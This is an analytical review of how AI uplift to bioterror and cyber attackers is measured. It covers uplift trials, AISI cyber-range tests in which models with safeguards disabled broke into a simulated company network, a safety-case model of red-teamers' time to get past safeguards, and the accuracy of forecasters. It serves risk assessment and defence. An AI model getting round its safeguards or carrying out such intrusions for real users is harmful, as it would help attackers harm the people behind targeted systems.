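Working as an agent, Mythos Preview did at least as well as the typical biologist who used it. Zhang and colleagues similarly found that models often did better alone than novices did with them, but the participants who used Mythos Preview had doctorates in biology.

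A rubric like this needs a known right answer, so it can't assess a plan for something nobody has done before. In a separate trial, ten biologists used Mythos Preview to plan a catastrophic biological scenario, and outside experts judged how much the model had helped and whether the plans would work. Anthropic called this an uplift trial but describes no group working without AI, so the graders had to estimate the uplift themselves. The company was looking for even one plan that combined substantial help from the model with a credible chance of success. The graders found none and considered the results similar to those for earlier models.

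Anthropic also had more than a dozen specialists question the model and rate its help from 0 to 4, the scale it later used for Mythos 5.1. The median was 2, two biologists gave a 3, and nobody gave a 4. For this model, the company said it would treat a median of 2 or more as a meaningful sign of CB-1 capability, and ratings of 4 from at least a third of the experts (and no fewer than three people) as a meaningful sign of CB-2. A rule like this makes an unwelcome result harder to dismiss, although setting the thresholds still takes judgment.

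Several of the specialists thought that the model helped most where the user knew least. One cautioned that people may simply be worse at noticing errors outside their own field. If so, ratings of help would be least reliable in the areas where they are highest, and adding graders with the same knowledge gaps wouldn't fix the problem.

Anthropic decided that Mythos Preview was not in CB-2. In June 2026, Anthropic concluded the same about Mythos 5, but added that without safeguards the model could significantly help well-resourced attackers.

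### AI agents in a simulated company network

Cyberattacks allow a more objective test, because researchers can have an AI agent attack a simulated network and check whether it got in. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) builds such networks, called cyber ranges, in consultation with the country's National Cyber Security Centre. In April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete AISI's simulation of a small, weakly defended company.

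In December, AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) announced results on a much harder range. AISI's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026) describes Zero Energy as a company network whose security design had been reviewed. AISI deliberately planted no way in, so the models had to find their own. GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 runs. GPT-6 Astra succeeded in 11, and an unrelated technical fault stopped its twelfth, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI’s GPT-6.2 Astra Completes All 12 Tests* (2026). The older GPT-5.6 Sol never succeeded.

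Twelve runs are enough to establish a difference this large. GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12, so we can be 95% confident that its success rate on Zero Energy is at least 78%. But every run used that same network, so the results are much weaker evidence of how many other networks the model could break into.

The test conditions favored the attacker. AISI had switched off the models' safeguards, so the results don't show what an ordinary user could do with the public versions. According to Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026), no security team was watching the network, and an error in the setup gave the model a head start. GPT-6.2 Astra's fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes, during which a real company might notice an intruder. The computing cost of that run was an estimated $50.

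AISI said that the results highlighted a rapid advance in cyber capability since April. The results also bear on OpenAI's decision to put Astra in its highest cyber risk category, "Critical". A model qualifies if it can either find and exploit unknown flaws in many hardened systems, or plan and carry out new kinds of attack on hardened targets when given only a general goal. Zero Energy is good evidence for the second ability because the models found their own route without human help. It is still a matter of judgment whether one unmonitored network is enough to represent "hardened targets".

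Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* was more cautious, concluding that the model could pose a meaningful risk to real systems but could not successfully attack fully hardened targets. The two organizations used different tests and may have meant different things by "hardened". On Irregular's shorter challenges in avoiding detection, GPT-6 Astra scored 52% and GPT-5.6 Sol 51%. If these scores are right, the newer model improved least at avoiding detection, which is the skill that matters most when defenders are present, and Zero Energy had no defenders.

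Irregular's figures also show how much a result depends on the difficulty of the test. GPT-5.6 Sol averaged 94% on Irregular's short simulations of network attacks but failed every attempt at Zero Energy, so either result alone would be a very misleading measure of the model.

Neither evaluation measures uplift directly, because AISI compared AI models with each other, not attackers with and without AI. For a person with no hacking skills, the baseline is close to zero, so nearly all of an agent's success would be uplift. A professional team might have got into the same network without AI, which would mainly make the attack faster and cheaper. To measure that, AISI would need human teams to attempt Zero Energy without the models. Defenders can't wait for that comparison. Constantin (2026) reports in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* that after the test,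 the National Cyber Security Centre urged organizations to reassess their resilience immediately.

### From safeguard tests to expected harm

Red teams also attack the safeguards themselves. If a tester needs 40 hours to get a dangerous answer from a model, whether the model is safe depends on how long real attackers would keep trying. *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, 2025) shows how a developer could work this out. A safety case is a structured argument, with evidence, that a system's risk is below a stated level. The paper's example involves an imaginary developer and attackers with little experience and less than $30,000.

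Testers try to get the model to fulfill a set of harmful requests, and the developer records how many requests each tester succeeds with and how long it takes. The results form a curve that shows how long it takes to get any given amount of help. An uplift model then multiplies attempts per year, the average chance of success and the harm per success, once for attackers with the safeguarded assistant and once for attackers with no assistant, and subtracts the second result from the first.

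In this model, the average chance of success depends on how long attackers persist and how their chances grow over time. Safeguards slow attackers down without making an attack impossible, so more attackers give up before they succeed.

Suppose, as an invented example, that half of attackers give up after one month and half after six. Every hour of useful work with the assistant costs another hour getting past its safeguards, so six months with the safeguarded model achieve only as much as three months without safeguards. The chances of success might look like this:

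| | Attackers who quit after one month | Attackers who quit after six months | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI assistant | 0% | 2% | 1% |
| Assistant without safeguards | 4% | 10% | 7% |
| Assistant with safeguards | 1% | 7% | 4% |

With two attempts a year and $1 billion of harm per success, expected harm is $20 million a year with no assistant, $140 million with an unprotected one and $80 million with a protected one. The safeguards therefore halve the uplift, from $120 million to $60 million. They would remove three-quarters of it if every attacker gave up after a month, but only three-eighths if every attacker lasted six months. All three estimates use the same result from the testers and differ only in the assumption about attackers' patience.

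Experts supply most of the numbers in the uplift model, including that assumption, the number of attempts, the harm per success and the chance of success without AI. They also estimate the chance of success with an unprotected assistant, using tests of the AI model's abilities. The safeguard test supplies only the time that safeguards add. The uplift model is still useful for connecting safeguard tests to decisions about release, the role it is given in *Making safeguard evaluations actionable* by AISI, which collaborated on the safety case.

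Clymer and colleagues acknowledge that some of their assumptions are false and suggest choosing values that err toward overestimating risk. For example, they hold the number of attempts fixed, although Righetti's model of bioterrorism suggests that AI could do much of its damage by leading more people to try. They also assume that attackers will make the same requests however long the safeguards delay them. Under that assumption, very strong safeguards could make an attacker with AI less successful than one without it. A real attacker would more likely give up on the assistant and go back to the internet.

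The safety case continues after release, because many more people will then be looking for ways around the safeguards. In one simulation, the safeguards suddenly stop working and the risk takes three months to exceed the developer's threshold, so a developer that can respond within one month would be in time. A one-month response would be too slow for an attack that needs only a few answers or a few days, and Clymer and colleagues leave such cases open. They call their uplift model a "toy model" with highly uncertain parameters, but consider it better than having no model.

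### Between a good score and a real attack

RAND and OpenAI tested planning and access to information, but neither asked anyone to carry out a plan. Even a perfect score on Anthropic's virology rubric would fall far short of showing that someone could perform the procedure, which is difficult for experts. A failing grade can also understate what an attacker could do, because a rejected plan could become workable if its author had another year to correct it or a colleague who noticed the errors.

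Past attacks suggest that attackers lack more than good information. OpenAI found that step-by-step methods for dangerous biological work were easier to find online than it had expected, but bioterrorism has been rare. Mouton and colleagues cite a database of 209,706 terrorist attacks over 50 years, of which 36 (about 0.02%) used a biological weapon. The median death toll in those 36 was zero. If most would-be attackers fail for lack of laboratory skill, or never try, better plans may change little. But these records mostly cover people without capable AI, so they can't rule out that AI help with many stages at once would make a large difference.

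For cyberattacks the gap is narrower, since the agent in a simulation performs the attack itself. But Zero Energy provides evidence for only one factor in a pathway model, the chance that an attempt succeeds when the attacker has an unrestricted model and nobody is defending the network. Estimating the number of successful attacks next year would also require judging how many attackers will get such a model, which networks they will choose and how quickly defenders will react. The number of successful attacks could fall even if AISI's result is correct, because defenders might use the same models to find and fix the flaws first.

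## How accurate expert predictions of uplift have been

Experts have to judge what a laboratory result, a plan's score or a simulated break-in implies about real attacks. Their judgments are hard to check because large attacks almost never happen. The Active Site trial allowed a rare check, because its main result was a count of successes and researchers collected predictions before revealing it.

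### Forecasts of the Active Site trial

Active Site contacted the Forecasting Research Institute in August 2025, the trial's last month. The institute asked 30 superforecasters, 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virologists what share of the novices would complete all three core laboratory tasks, with and without AI. Their median answers were:

| Forecasters | Internet only | With AI |
|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters | 8% | 16% |
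| Biosecurity experts | Between the other two groups | Between the other two groups |
| Virologists | 30% | 40% |
| All 77 respondents | 12% | 27% |
| Actual result | 6.6% | 5.2% |

Most respondents overestimated how well the novices would do and greatly overestimated how much the AI would help them. The first error may be partly due to chance. Only five of the 76 people in the internet-only group succeeded, which gives a 95% confidence interval of about 3% to 15%, so a forecast of 12% could have been right about how hard the tasks were. Chance is a poor explanation for the second error, because the AI group's interval of about 2% to 13% excludes the median forecast of 27% and even the superforecasters' 16%.

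Hong and colleagues, who designed the trial, planned for 18.8% without AI and 40.4% with it. These figures were further off than the median forecaster's. Planning figures aren't quite forecasts, but these suggest that knowing the tasks well didn't prevent the error.

Virologists made the largest errors, mostly in predicting how many novices would succeed without AI. They expected 30%, more than four times the actual rate, perhaps because experienced virologists forget how easily beginners can kill cells. They were not clearly worse than anyone else at predicting the effect of AI. Their medians imply that AI would raise the success rate by a third, while the superforecasters' medians imply that it would double. The superforecasters did better mainly because they knew, or guessed, that laboratory work is hard for novices.

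The differences between groups were also not statistically significant at the usual cutoff of 0.05. When the institute compared the virologists with everyone else, the p-values (the chance that luck alone would produce a difference at least as large) were 0.065 for the AI group and 0.179 for the internet-only group. For the superforecasters against the two expert groups combined, whose medians were 20% without AI and 40% with it, the values were 0.727 and 0.239. The institute used t-tests, which compare averages, and a few extreme answers can move an average a long way. That may be why the difference was not significant even where the medians were 8% and 20%.

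The institute also used the bootstrap, which repeatedly draws new samples from the existing respondents to see how much the result varies. In more than 75% of these samples, superforecasters had the lowest medians, followed by biosecurity experts and then virologists. The institute calls this ordering robust, but "more likely than not" would be a better description, because up to a quarter of the samples gave a different order.

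Scores on all 12 questions about the trial that had known answers are a stronger sign that the groups differed. The 15 most accurate respondents included ten superforecasters, five biosecurity experts and no virologists. If accuracy were unrelated to group, a top 15 with no virologists would occur only about 1.5% of the time. However, the institute tried several cutoffs before choosing the top fifth. The 12 questions also concern a single trial, so anyone who correctly guessed that novices would struggle probably did well on many of them.

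### How much the result changed forecasts of an epidemic

The same people had agreed about novices in a laboratory, but they disagreed widely about the chance that a human-caused outbreak in 2028 would kill at least 100,000 people or do at least $1 trillion of damage. Their median estimate was 0.3%, and the middle half of their answers ran from 0.005% to 1%, a two-hundredfold range. The 15 people who forecast the trial most accurately had a median of 0.18%, with the middle half of their answers between 0.01% and 0.725%.

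Three months later, 65 of the 77 answered again after learning the trial's results. Twenty-six lowered their outbreak forecast, 30 kept it the same and nine raised it, and the median fell from 0.3% to 0.2%. Among the 15 most accurate, the median fell from 0.18% to 0.10%.

A small change in the outbreak forecasts is reasonable because the question covered laboratory accidents as well as deliberate attacks, and a trial of novices provides little evidence about accidents or people who are already skilled. Respondents lowered the probability they gave to novices making a virus from start to finish by much more.

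They also said how a different result in a future trial would change their forecasts. If 25% of novices succeeded with AI and 5% without it, the median outbreak forecast would be 0.7%, so a fivefold uplift in the laboratory would only about double the forecast risk. If half of the novices succeeded, the forecast would be 1.3%.

The median forecast was that 7% of the AI group would succeed if the trial were repeated with 2026 models, and 11% if it were repeated in 2030. The middle half of the forecasts for 2026 ran from 6% to 7.5%, a difference of about one person in a group of 77, although chance alone could easily move the result by two people. The respondents had just been surprised by the low result of 5.2% and had seen one another's answers, so their forecasts may have stayed too close to that figure. Rodriguez and colleagues found that 2026 models no longer make several of the mistakes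 that misled the novices, which is a reason to expect a higher success rate. Only a repeat of the trial would show whether the respondents overcorrected for their earlier error.

### Predictions of AI progress have mostly been too slow

Experts have tended to predict that AI models would gain abilities later than they did. In the 2025 biorisk survey, most experts thought the listed abilities would probably arrive between 2030 and 2040, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards*. Most participants didn't expect AI to match the best team of virologists on the Virology Capabilities Test until after 2030. OpenAI's o3 did so by April 2025, within about four months of the survey's start. A second listed ability, giving good answers to long questions about biological threats, had probably arrived too.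 METR notes that o3 outperformed 94% of virologists on troubleshooting questions in their own specialties.

For cyberattacks, the outcome is less certain. Halstead and Righetti asked experts and superforecasters when AI would enable a quarter of moderately skilled hackers, working alone for three months, to develop the kind of powerful exploit a destructive computer worm needs. In their summary, the median expert's date is 2031 and the median superforecaster's is 2029. A later chapter, on the first round of the survey, gives 2032 and 2030.

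All of these forecasts came before Claude Mythos Preview, and Halstead and Righetti say the forecasts "now appear conservative". Claude Opus 4.6 had turned a set of known Firefox flaws into working exploits twice in several hundred attempts, while Mythos Preview did so 181 times. But expert teams with large computing budgets obtained the most impressive results, and the forecast concerned moderately skilled individuals. Halstead and Righetti don't think AI has met their condition, though they find it hard to rule out that a model as capable as Mythos would meet it if its weights were published and it had no safeguards. The AI Security Institute's December results with newer models make an early date even more likely.

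A larger survey shows a similar problem with cyber and biological risks in particular. The research organization Epoch AI compared 421 people's forecasts for 2025 with what happened. The median forecast was that the best score on Cybench, one of the two benchmarks in SaferAI's cyber models, would rise from 35% to 62%, but it reached 82%. Forecasts for the other four benchmarks were closer, and the one for fixing software bugs was too high. Some people who underestimated Cybench hadn't extended the existing trend. Others expected developers to avoid publishing high hacking scores for fear of scrutiny.

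Half of these respondents expected machines to outperform people at every task by 2030. Yet their median probability that OpenAI would raise its risk rating for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons from "medium" to "high" in 2025 was only 30%, and the company did raise it. This single outcome is weak evidence of poor judgment, because events given a 30% chance should happen three times in ten. The rating was also a company's decision, so a forecaster could be wrong about it and still be right about how much novices gain, especially since novices with models from the same year did no better than those without in Active Site's core sequence.

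Forecasters have recently had trouble keeping up with AI progress, too. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* describes a survey that opened on April 20, 2026. One question asked about the longest software tasks AI could complete 80% of the time, measured by how long they take a skilled person. The best model at the time managed 1.5-hour tasks, and the median expert expected 3.4 hours by the end of the year. On May 8, before the survey closed, METR estimated 3.1 hours for Mythos Preview.

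Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared several groups' forecasts over 18 months. Superforecasters and the general public underestimated progress the most, AI experts underestimated it less, and leaders of AI companies were slightly too optimistic. Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), in *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions*, scored their own scenario of very rapid progress and found that measurable progress had run at about 65% of the pace they predicted, an estimate they raised to about 75% in July 2026.

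Someone estimating future uplift has to predict both how capable AI will be and how much a given capability will help an attacker. Forecasters have mostly underestimated AI capabilities and, in the one good test available, overestimated how much a given capability helps. These errors partly offset each other, so a forecast of risk could be roughly right even if both predictions behind it were wrong. But the forecast could be too low if the next models are both more capable than expected and easier for novices to use.

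The institute's two biorisk surveys are also hard to reconcile. In the first, the median expert put the annual risk of an epidemic in 2028 at 1.5% if AI matched the virologists by early 2026. AI had matched them by the time of the Active Site survey, yet the median forecast there was 0.3%, even though the new question covered a slightly broader event. The two panels were different, and some respondents may not have known about o3's score. Still, experts may overstate how much a test result would change their minds.

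### What the forecasting tournament adds

A single trial gives only one test of forecasters' accuracy, however many people forecast its result. In the 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT), 89 superforecasters and 80 experts forecast threats such as pandemics, nuclear war and AI. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports on the 38 of the tournament's 172 questions that now have answers.

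Superforecasters and experts working in their own fields were almost equally accurate. The best and worst of these groups differed by 0.18 standard deviations, which was not statistically significant. Superforecasters and experts both did far better than educated members of the public, who scored 1.82 standard deviations below the median participant.

On AI, though, the experts did better. These are the average probabilities that each group gave to results that actually occurred:

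| Result | Domain experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH, a mathematics benchmark | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| Score on MMLU, a test of general knowledge | 25% | 7.2% |
| Score on QuALITY, a test of reading long texts | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| AI gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad in 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |

The same forecasters were too optimistic about green technology. They expected machines to capture at least 30 times as much carbon dioxide from the air in 2024 as they did, and hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost much less than it does. So the forecasters underestimated AI but not technology in general, and adding a few years of progress to every forecast wouldn't fix their errors.

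The superforecasters may have this record because they tend to expect little change. That would have helped them predict the results of Active Site's trial with novices and hurt them on AI benchmarks. If so, their success in the trial is no reason to prefer their estimates where AI has recently made large gains.

Neither group of individual forecasters beat the simple methods of assuming that nothing would change or extending the current trend. The median of the participants' forecasts was about one standard deviation more accurate than a typical individual's forecast. There was weak evidence that the median beat the assumption of no change, but it didn't beat extending the trend.

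The assumption of no change did well partly because many questions concerned unlikely events that didn't happen. Forecasts of rare attacks are very hard to score for the same reason. Suppose an attack has a 1% chance of happening each year. A forecaster who says 0% every year will be right about 99 times in 100. The Brier score, a common scoring rule, squares the gap between the forecast and the outcome, so lower is better. On average, the forecaster who says 0% will score 0.0100, and one who correctly says 1% will score 0.0099. It would take an extremely long record to tell them apart, even though the first forecaster dismissed the danger completely.

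The institute also found no significant correlation between participants' accuracy on the 38 short-term questions and their views of long-term risk, so their forecasting record can't settle the disagreement.

Williams's *What do XPT results tell us about biorisk?* reports a survey taken after the tournament, in which the median superforecaster put the chance of human extinction from an engineered pathogen by 2100 at 0.01% and the median biorisk expert put it at 1%. Only seven biorisk experts answered. The experts also expected fewer biological attacks with more than 100,000 deaths by 2050 than the superforecasters did, even though they thought extinction was much more likely. Williams suggests that one or both groups may not have connected their overall estimates to particular routes to harm, or that the experts were thinking of routes the questions didn't cover.

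Participants also disagreed about which past events to count when choosing a historical rate to start from. Some wanted to count only confirmed biological attacks, and others wanted to include attempts or suspected cases. Most counted only events that would have met the question's definition, and for most questions about biological weapons there had been none. A forecaster can adjust a historical rate of 2% up or down, but a rate of zero gives no indication of how far to raise it.

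### Why consistency is a poor substitute for accuracy

When nobody knows the right answers, researchers can at least check whether experts' answers are consistent. For example, in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, SaferAI tested whether its nine experts gave wider ranges the further they were from the group's average. The correlations ranged from 0.08 to 0.8.

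Even a perfect correlation wouldn't show that an expert was accurate. Suppose the group's average estimate of a probability is 20% and the true value is 60%. An expert who answers 20% with a narrow range fits the expected pattern perfectly. One who answers 55% with an equally narrow range doesn't fit it, but is much closer to the truth and may know something the others don't.

A high correlation doesn't necessarily mean that an expert took disagreement into account, either. Someone who always gives a range from half their best guess to double it will have the widest ranges for the largest numbers. Unusually large guesses tend to be far from the group's average, so width and distance will rise together even if the expert ignores everyone else.

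Comparing human experts with simulated ones doesn't establish accuracy either. The simulated experts' estimates of probabilities were within 6% of the human experts' on average, but their estimates of quantities, such as the number of attackers, were up to 70% lower. The researchers infer that models built on simulated experts may underestimate the total risk. This assumes the human experts were closer to the truth, which nobody has been able to check.

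### Evidence from fields with better feedback

Forecasters outside biosecurity also tend to expect too much from an intervention. *Forecasting Social Science* examines 53,298 forecasts for 100 research projects, 66 of which have results. On average, people overestimated the effects that researchers were testing, but the average forecast still predicted well which effects would be larger. Academics were only slightly more accurate than others. The overestimate of AI's help in the Active Site trial may therefore be an example of a common error. If forecasts of uplift follow the same pattern, experts may be better at ranking AI models by how much they help attackers than at estimating how much each one helps.

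Evidence on longer forecasts is scarce. *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) describes a survey in which academics and superforecasters predicted the effects of development programs two to nine years later. The two groups did not differ significantly in accuracy. The paper treats this as consistent with trusting superforecasters' lower estimates of biological catastrophe, but acknowledges that development programs are a distant comparison. The result is at most a reason not to favor the experts' estimates over the superforecasters'.

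Roger Cooke's work on calibration provides some of the best evidence that experts differ in skill and that researchers can measure the difference. In 2017 Abigail Colson and Cooke reviewed 33 studies that had weighted experts by their answers to seed questions, for which the true answers are known. These performance weights did better than equal weights in 32 of the studies when tested on the same questions used to set them. When Colson and Cooke set the weights with most of the questions and tested them on the rest, performance weights did better in 26. That is a real advantage, but the test questions came from the same set as the questions that determined the weights. The result shows that skill carries over between similar questions in one field, but it doesn't show that skill extends to unprecedented attacks.

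Confidence in superforecasters comes mainly from the psychologist Philip Tetlock's research. In a study published in 2005, Tetlock followed 284 political experts for about two decades and found that they struggled to beat simple rules such as extending a trend. He and his colleagues later recruited thousands of volunteers for a forecasting tournament funded by US intelligence and called the top 2% superforecasters. Most of these superforecasters stayed well above average in later years.

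Many of the tournament's questions had answers within weeks or months. In September 2011, for example, participants had to predict whether Silvio Berlusconi would leave office in Italy before October. They could see their mistakes and soon try again on similar questions. Forecasters of catastrophic attacks get almost no such practice. If one person puts the annual risk of a major human-caused epidemic at 0.3% and another at 1.5%, the two medians from the 2025 biorisk survey, then fifty years without such an epidemic would have a probability of 86% under the first estimate and 47% under the second. Those fifty years would favor the first estimate by less than two to one, and the calculation assumes the risk stays constant, which it won't if AI keeps improving.

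Other research compares experts with formulas. In 1954 the psychologist Paul Meehl reviewed about twenty studies of predictions such as whether a patient would recover or a prisoner would break parole. A formula applied to recorded facts did at least as well as a professional's overall impression in nearly all the studies. In 2000 William Grove and colleagues reached a similar conclusion from 136 studies. Formulas were about 10% more accurate on average, and professionals were substantially better in only 6% to 16% of the studies, depending on the analysis. In a 2006 review, Stefanía Ægisdóttir and colleagues estimated the formulas' average advantage at about 13%.

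These results don't show that pathway models are more accurate than direct estimates, because researchers derived most of the formulas from records of many people whose outcomes were already known. No comparable records exist for attempted AI-assisted epidemics. The values in a pathway model come largely from the same experts whose overall judgment the model is supposed to improve on.

Meehl's point about consistency may apply here. A formula always gives the same answer for the same inputs, while a person's answer can vary with mood or with whatever case came to mind first. In 1979 the psychologist Robyn Dawes showed that even formulas that weighted every variable equally often beat expert judgment, as long as someone had chosen sensible variables. That is a reason to combine judgments by a fixed rule. But Dawes could check each formula against outcomes, while an analyst who leaves an important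 factor out of a bioterrorism model may never discover the omission.

AI systems may soon supply many of the forecasts. *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (Alexander, 2026) reports that they now equal or beat the best people on traditional forecasting questions. It lists conditional questions, which ask what would follow if something else happened, as one of the remaining challenges. Uplift is a conditional question because it compares what attackers would achieve with AI and without it. Only one of those situations will occur, so researchers can never fully check a forecast of uplift against events. Randomized trials come closest to getting around this problem. Forecasts of future trial results are therefore among the few predictions of uplift that researchers can score directly, whether people or AI systems make them.

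## Whether breaking a question into parts gives better estimates

Halstead and Righetti compared a pathway model with direct estimates by asking the same people for both. They studied destructive computer worms, malicious programs that copy themselves from machine to machine. With the Forecasting Research Institute, they invited 33 people to a two-wave pilot survey. In July and August 2025, 13 superforecasters and eight cybersecurity experts answered. In December 2025 and January 2026, 13 superforecasters answered again but only four experts did, so a single expert could move the median a long way.

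The survey can show whether the methods agree and where any difference comes from, but not which method was more accurate, because nobody knows the true risk.

### Two kinds of estimate from one group

The model covers five classes of attacker, from lone hobbyists to state teams of a thousand, and needs two judgments about each. Capability is the chance that attackers in the class could launch a major attack within a year. Willingness is the chance that at least one of them would do so if able. The model combines these with the damage per attack:

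chance that a class attacks (p) = capability × willingness

expected damage = [1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)(1 − p₃)(1 − p₄)(1 − p₅)] × damage per attack

The part in square brackets is the chance that at least one class attacks, which is one minus the chance that none does. The model stops at the first major attack of the year because that attack might lead to better defenses or inspire imitators.

Respondents first assumed no further progress in AI. They then assumed that AI let a quarter of moderately skilled hackers develop the kind of exploit such an attack needs. For this second case, the model changes capability but keeps willingness and damage the same, and it assumes that defenders gain nothing from AI. Respondents also estimated the risk directly in two ways:

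| Estimate | Experts (median) | Superforecasters (median) |
|---|---|---|
| Model: added damage from the year's first major attack | Roughly $1–10 billion | Roughly $1–10 billion |
| Direct: chance in 2026 of an attack costing at least $10 billion | From about 12% to 41% | From about 5% to 15% |
| Direct: damage from all such attacks in 2026 | From $15 billion to $67 billion | From $10 billion to $33 billion |

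The direct estimates of total damage make AI look much more dangerous than the model does, with medians rising by $52 billion and $23 billion, but the figures aren't fully comparable. The model counts only the first major attack, while the direct estimates count every attack in the year. The model's inputs also came from the later wave, which had half as many experts. And Halstead and Righetti chose the range for damage per attack themselves, from $1 billion to $150 billion, because they considered it a question more for economists than for cybersecurity experts.

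Counting every attack, instead of only the first, probably explains little of the gap. If attacks happen independently, a 12% chance of at least one in a year means an average of about 0.13 attacks, so attacks after the first add only about 6% to the expected damage. If the chance is 41%, they add less than a third. Later attacks would add much more only if one attack tended to set off others.

The two direct questions also produced different estimates. Halstead and Righetti converted the baseline chance of a $10 billion attack into expected damage by assuming that such an attack would cost between $10 billion and $100 billion. This gave $2.4 billion a year for the experts and about $1 billion for the superforecasters. When the survey asked about total damage, the same groups gave $15 billion and $10 billion, about six and ten times as much. Some of the difference may come from the assumed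 cost, because respondents also gave a small chance to damage above $1 trillion.

Halstead and Righetti find the higher baselines implausible. Since 2009, two attacks of this kind have each caused at least $1 billion in damage, one about $1 billion and the other about $10 billion, so the average is on the order of $1 billion a year. Smaller attacks probably don't add enough to reach the higher baselines, because worms spread exponentially and the largest should cause most of the damage.

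That is a good argument against blaming small attacks, but it also makes the historical average less reliable. If rare, enormous attacks account for most of the expected damage, a seventeen-year record may not include one. An attack that cost $100 billion and happened once every twenty years on average would add $5 billion a year to expected damage, yet a seventeen-year record would have about a 42% chance of containing none. According to the paper, worse versions of the two past attacks could have cost about $100 billion.

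The researchers' calculation may also have pushed the totals up. Respondents gave a probability for each of several ranges of damage, and the researchers multiplied each probability by the damage for that range and added the results. The median superforecaster gave a 0.1% chance of damage between $1 trillion and $10 trillion. If $5 trillion represents that range, this answer alone adds $5 billion a year, half the median total of $10 billion. Someone who meant "almost impossible" might just as easily have written 0.01%, which would add only $500 million. Respondents saw their totals and could correct them, but $10 billion may not have looked wrong to someone with no better figure in mind.

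The proportional changes varied much less. All four direct medians rose by a factor of three to five. The same people gave all of these answers, so the agreement is weak evidence that the factor is right, but it suggests that they had a clearer idea of how much this ability would help attackers than of how large the risk already was.

### What the model's parts revealed

Asking about each part separately showed disagreements that the totals would have hidden. For teams of ten experienced hackers, the authors estimated willingness at 4%, while the median expert estimated 60% and the median superforecaster 90%. The authors argued that criminal groups of this size have strong reasons to avoid causing damage on a national or global scale, and that none had caused such damage even when they probably could have.

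Despite such differences, the model's results for the authors, experts and superforecasters were usually within a factor of ten of one another. They disagreed more about which attackers the risk came from. A developer choosing safeguards would need to know where the risk comes from, because respondents thought refusals and access limits would mostly hold back less skilled attackers.

The three results were also bound to agree to some extent, because all of them used the authors' damage range and because Halstead and Righetti had moved their own estimates roughly into line with the survey's where the evidence on capability was ambiguous.

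A direct estimate could avoid one weakness in the model's structure. The model treats everyone in a class as equally capable, so either all of them can carry out an attack or none can. If ten people in a class are willing and each has an independent 25% chance of being able, there is a 94% chance that at least one can attack. If all ten are able or unable together, as the model assumes, the chance is only 25%. Halstead and Righetti write that, in retrospect, it might have been better to include the number of attackers in each class as a separate factor. An expert who pictured thousands of hackers trying at once could have allowed for this in a direct estimate without noticing that the model didn't.

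### The reviewers of the bioterrorism model

Righetti had already tried a closer comparison. In March and April 2025, six experts and five superforecasters gave ranges for every factor in Righetti's model of epidemics caused by lone attackers. Each person then saw what their ranges implied and gave an "all things considered" estimate, which could differ from the implied one. They could revise their answers after seeing a summary of everyone's.

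Several reviewers departed from the model's result, but Righetti found it a good approximation to their overall judgments. The median expert ended up with a smaller effect from AI than Righetti did:

| Estimate | Righetti's model | Median expert's overall judgment |
|---|---|---|
| Annual chance of an epidemic, baseline | 0.15% | 0.2% |
| Annual chance of an epidemic, with AI | 1.0% | 0.6% |
| Expected deaths per year, baseline | 2,000 | 5,000 |
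| Expected deaths per year, with AI | 14,000 | 7,000 |

The median expert's probability tripled, but expected deaths rose by only 40%. A single person who gave all four figures would have to believe that an epidemic with AI would kill less than half as many people as one without it. More likely, the median answers to different questions came from different experts. A model can't produce this mismatch from one person's inputs, because it calculates the deaths from the probability.

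The agreement between the model and the overall judgments is weaker evidence than it seems. Reviewers had read a draft explaining Righetti's reasoning and saw the model's output immediately before giving their final estimates, and both could have anchored those estimates. Righetti saw showing reviewers the draft as a trade-off, because it also gave them more information.

Righetti also compared the model with the Forecasting Research Institute's 2025 biorisk survey, whose respondents hadn't seen the draft. In the survey's most similar scenario, the estimated risk rose from 0.3% to about 2%, nearly the same proportional increase as in Righetti's model. The survey's figures were higher than the model's, perhaps because they also covered laboratory accidents. But this comparison isn't fully independent either, since Righetti had used other answers from the survey when choosing several of the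 model's values.

Reviewers' estimates of the individual factors differed widely, and for some factors two reviewers' ranges didn't overlap. The median superforecaster's estimate of how likely science graduates were to attempt an attack was about three times Righetti's. Both groups thought that people without a science degree would do worse at the practical stages than Righetti had assumed. These differences push the result in opposite directions, so they partly cancel out when the model multiplies the factors.

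The reviewers became less certain as they moved from the early parts of the estimate toward the final harm. Their median range spanned about a factor of ten for the number of people capable of making a virus, a factor of a hundred for the chance of an epidemic, and a factor of a thousand for expected deaths. This increase may be reasonable, because each result depends on all the earlier ones and on an additional factor.

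Some reviewers found the parts hard to think about. One couldn't estimate practical success separately from laboratory success because the two were "too intertwined". Another worried about compounding errors and wrote, "I lose track of what I think as I work through". Such a reviewer might give a more meaningful answer to a single broad question.

Righetti had warned reviewers about a related problem, the multiple-stage fallacy. People who estimate a chain of steps often hesitate to call any step nearly certain, and they forget that someone who has passed the early steps is probably unusually able. An expert may feel little difference between 80% and 95% for a single step, but an attempt with ten steps succeeds 11% of the time at 80% each and 60% of the time at 95% each. Asking for an overall judgment at the end lets people notice when the product looks too low.

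### Narrow questions against broad ones

SaferAI's cyber study asked experts only about the parts. The main objection to this approach is that SaferAI's model leaves out effects that could greatly change the answer. If a type of attack became very profitable, more criminals would take it up. Companies losing money would improve their defenses, and governments might intervene if the damage became extreme. SaferAI's model includes the number of attackers and the harm per success, but no link between them. An expert asked how much damage to expect next year can take all of this into account. The expert can also consider everything known about a new AI model, while SaferAI described the AI model's ability in its questions by the hardest benchmark task it could solve.

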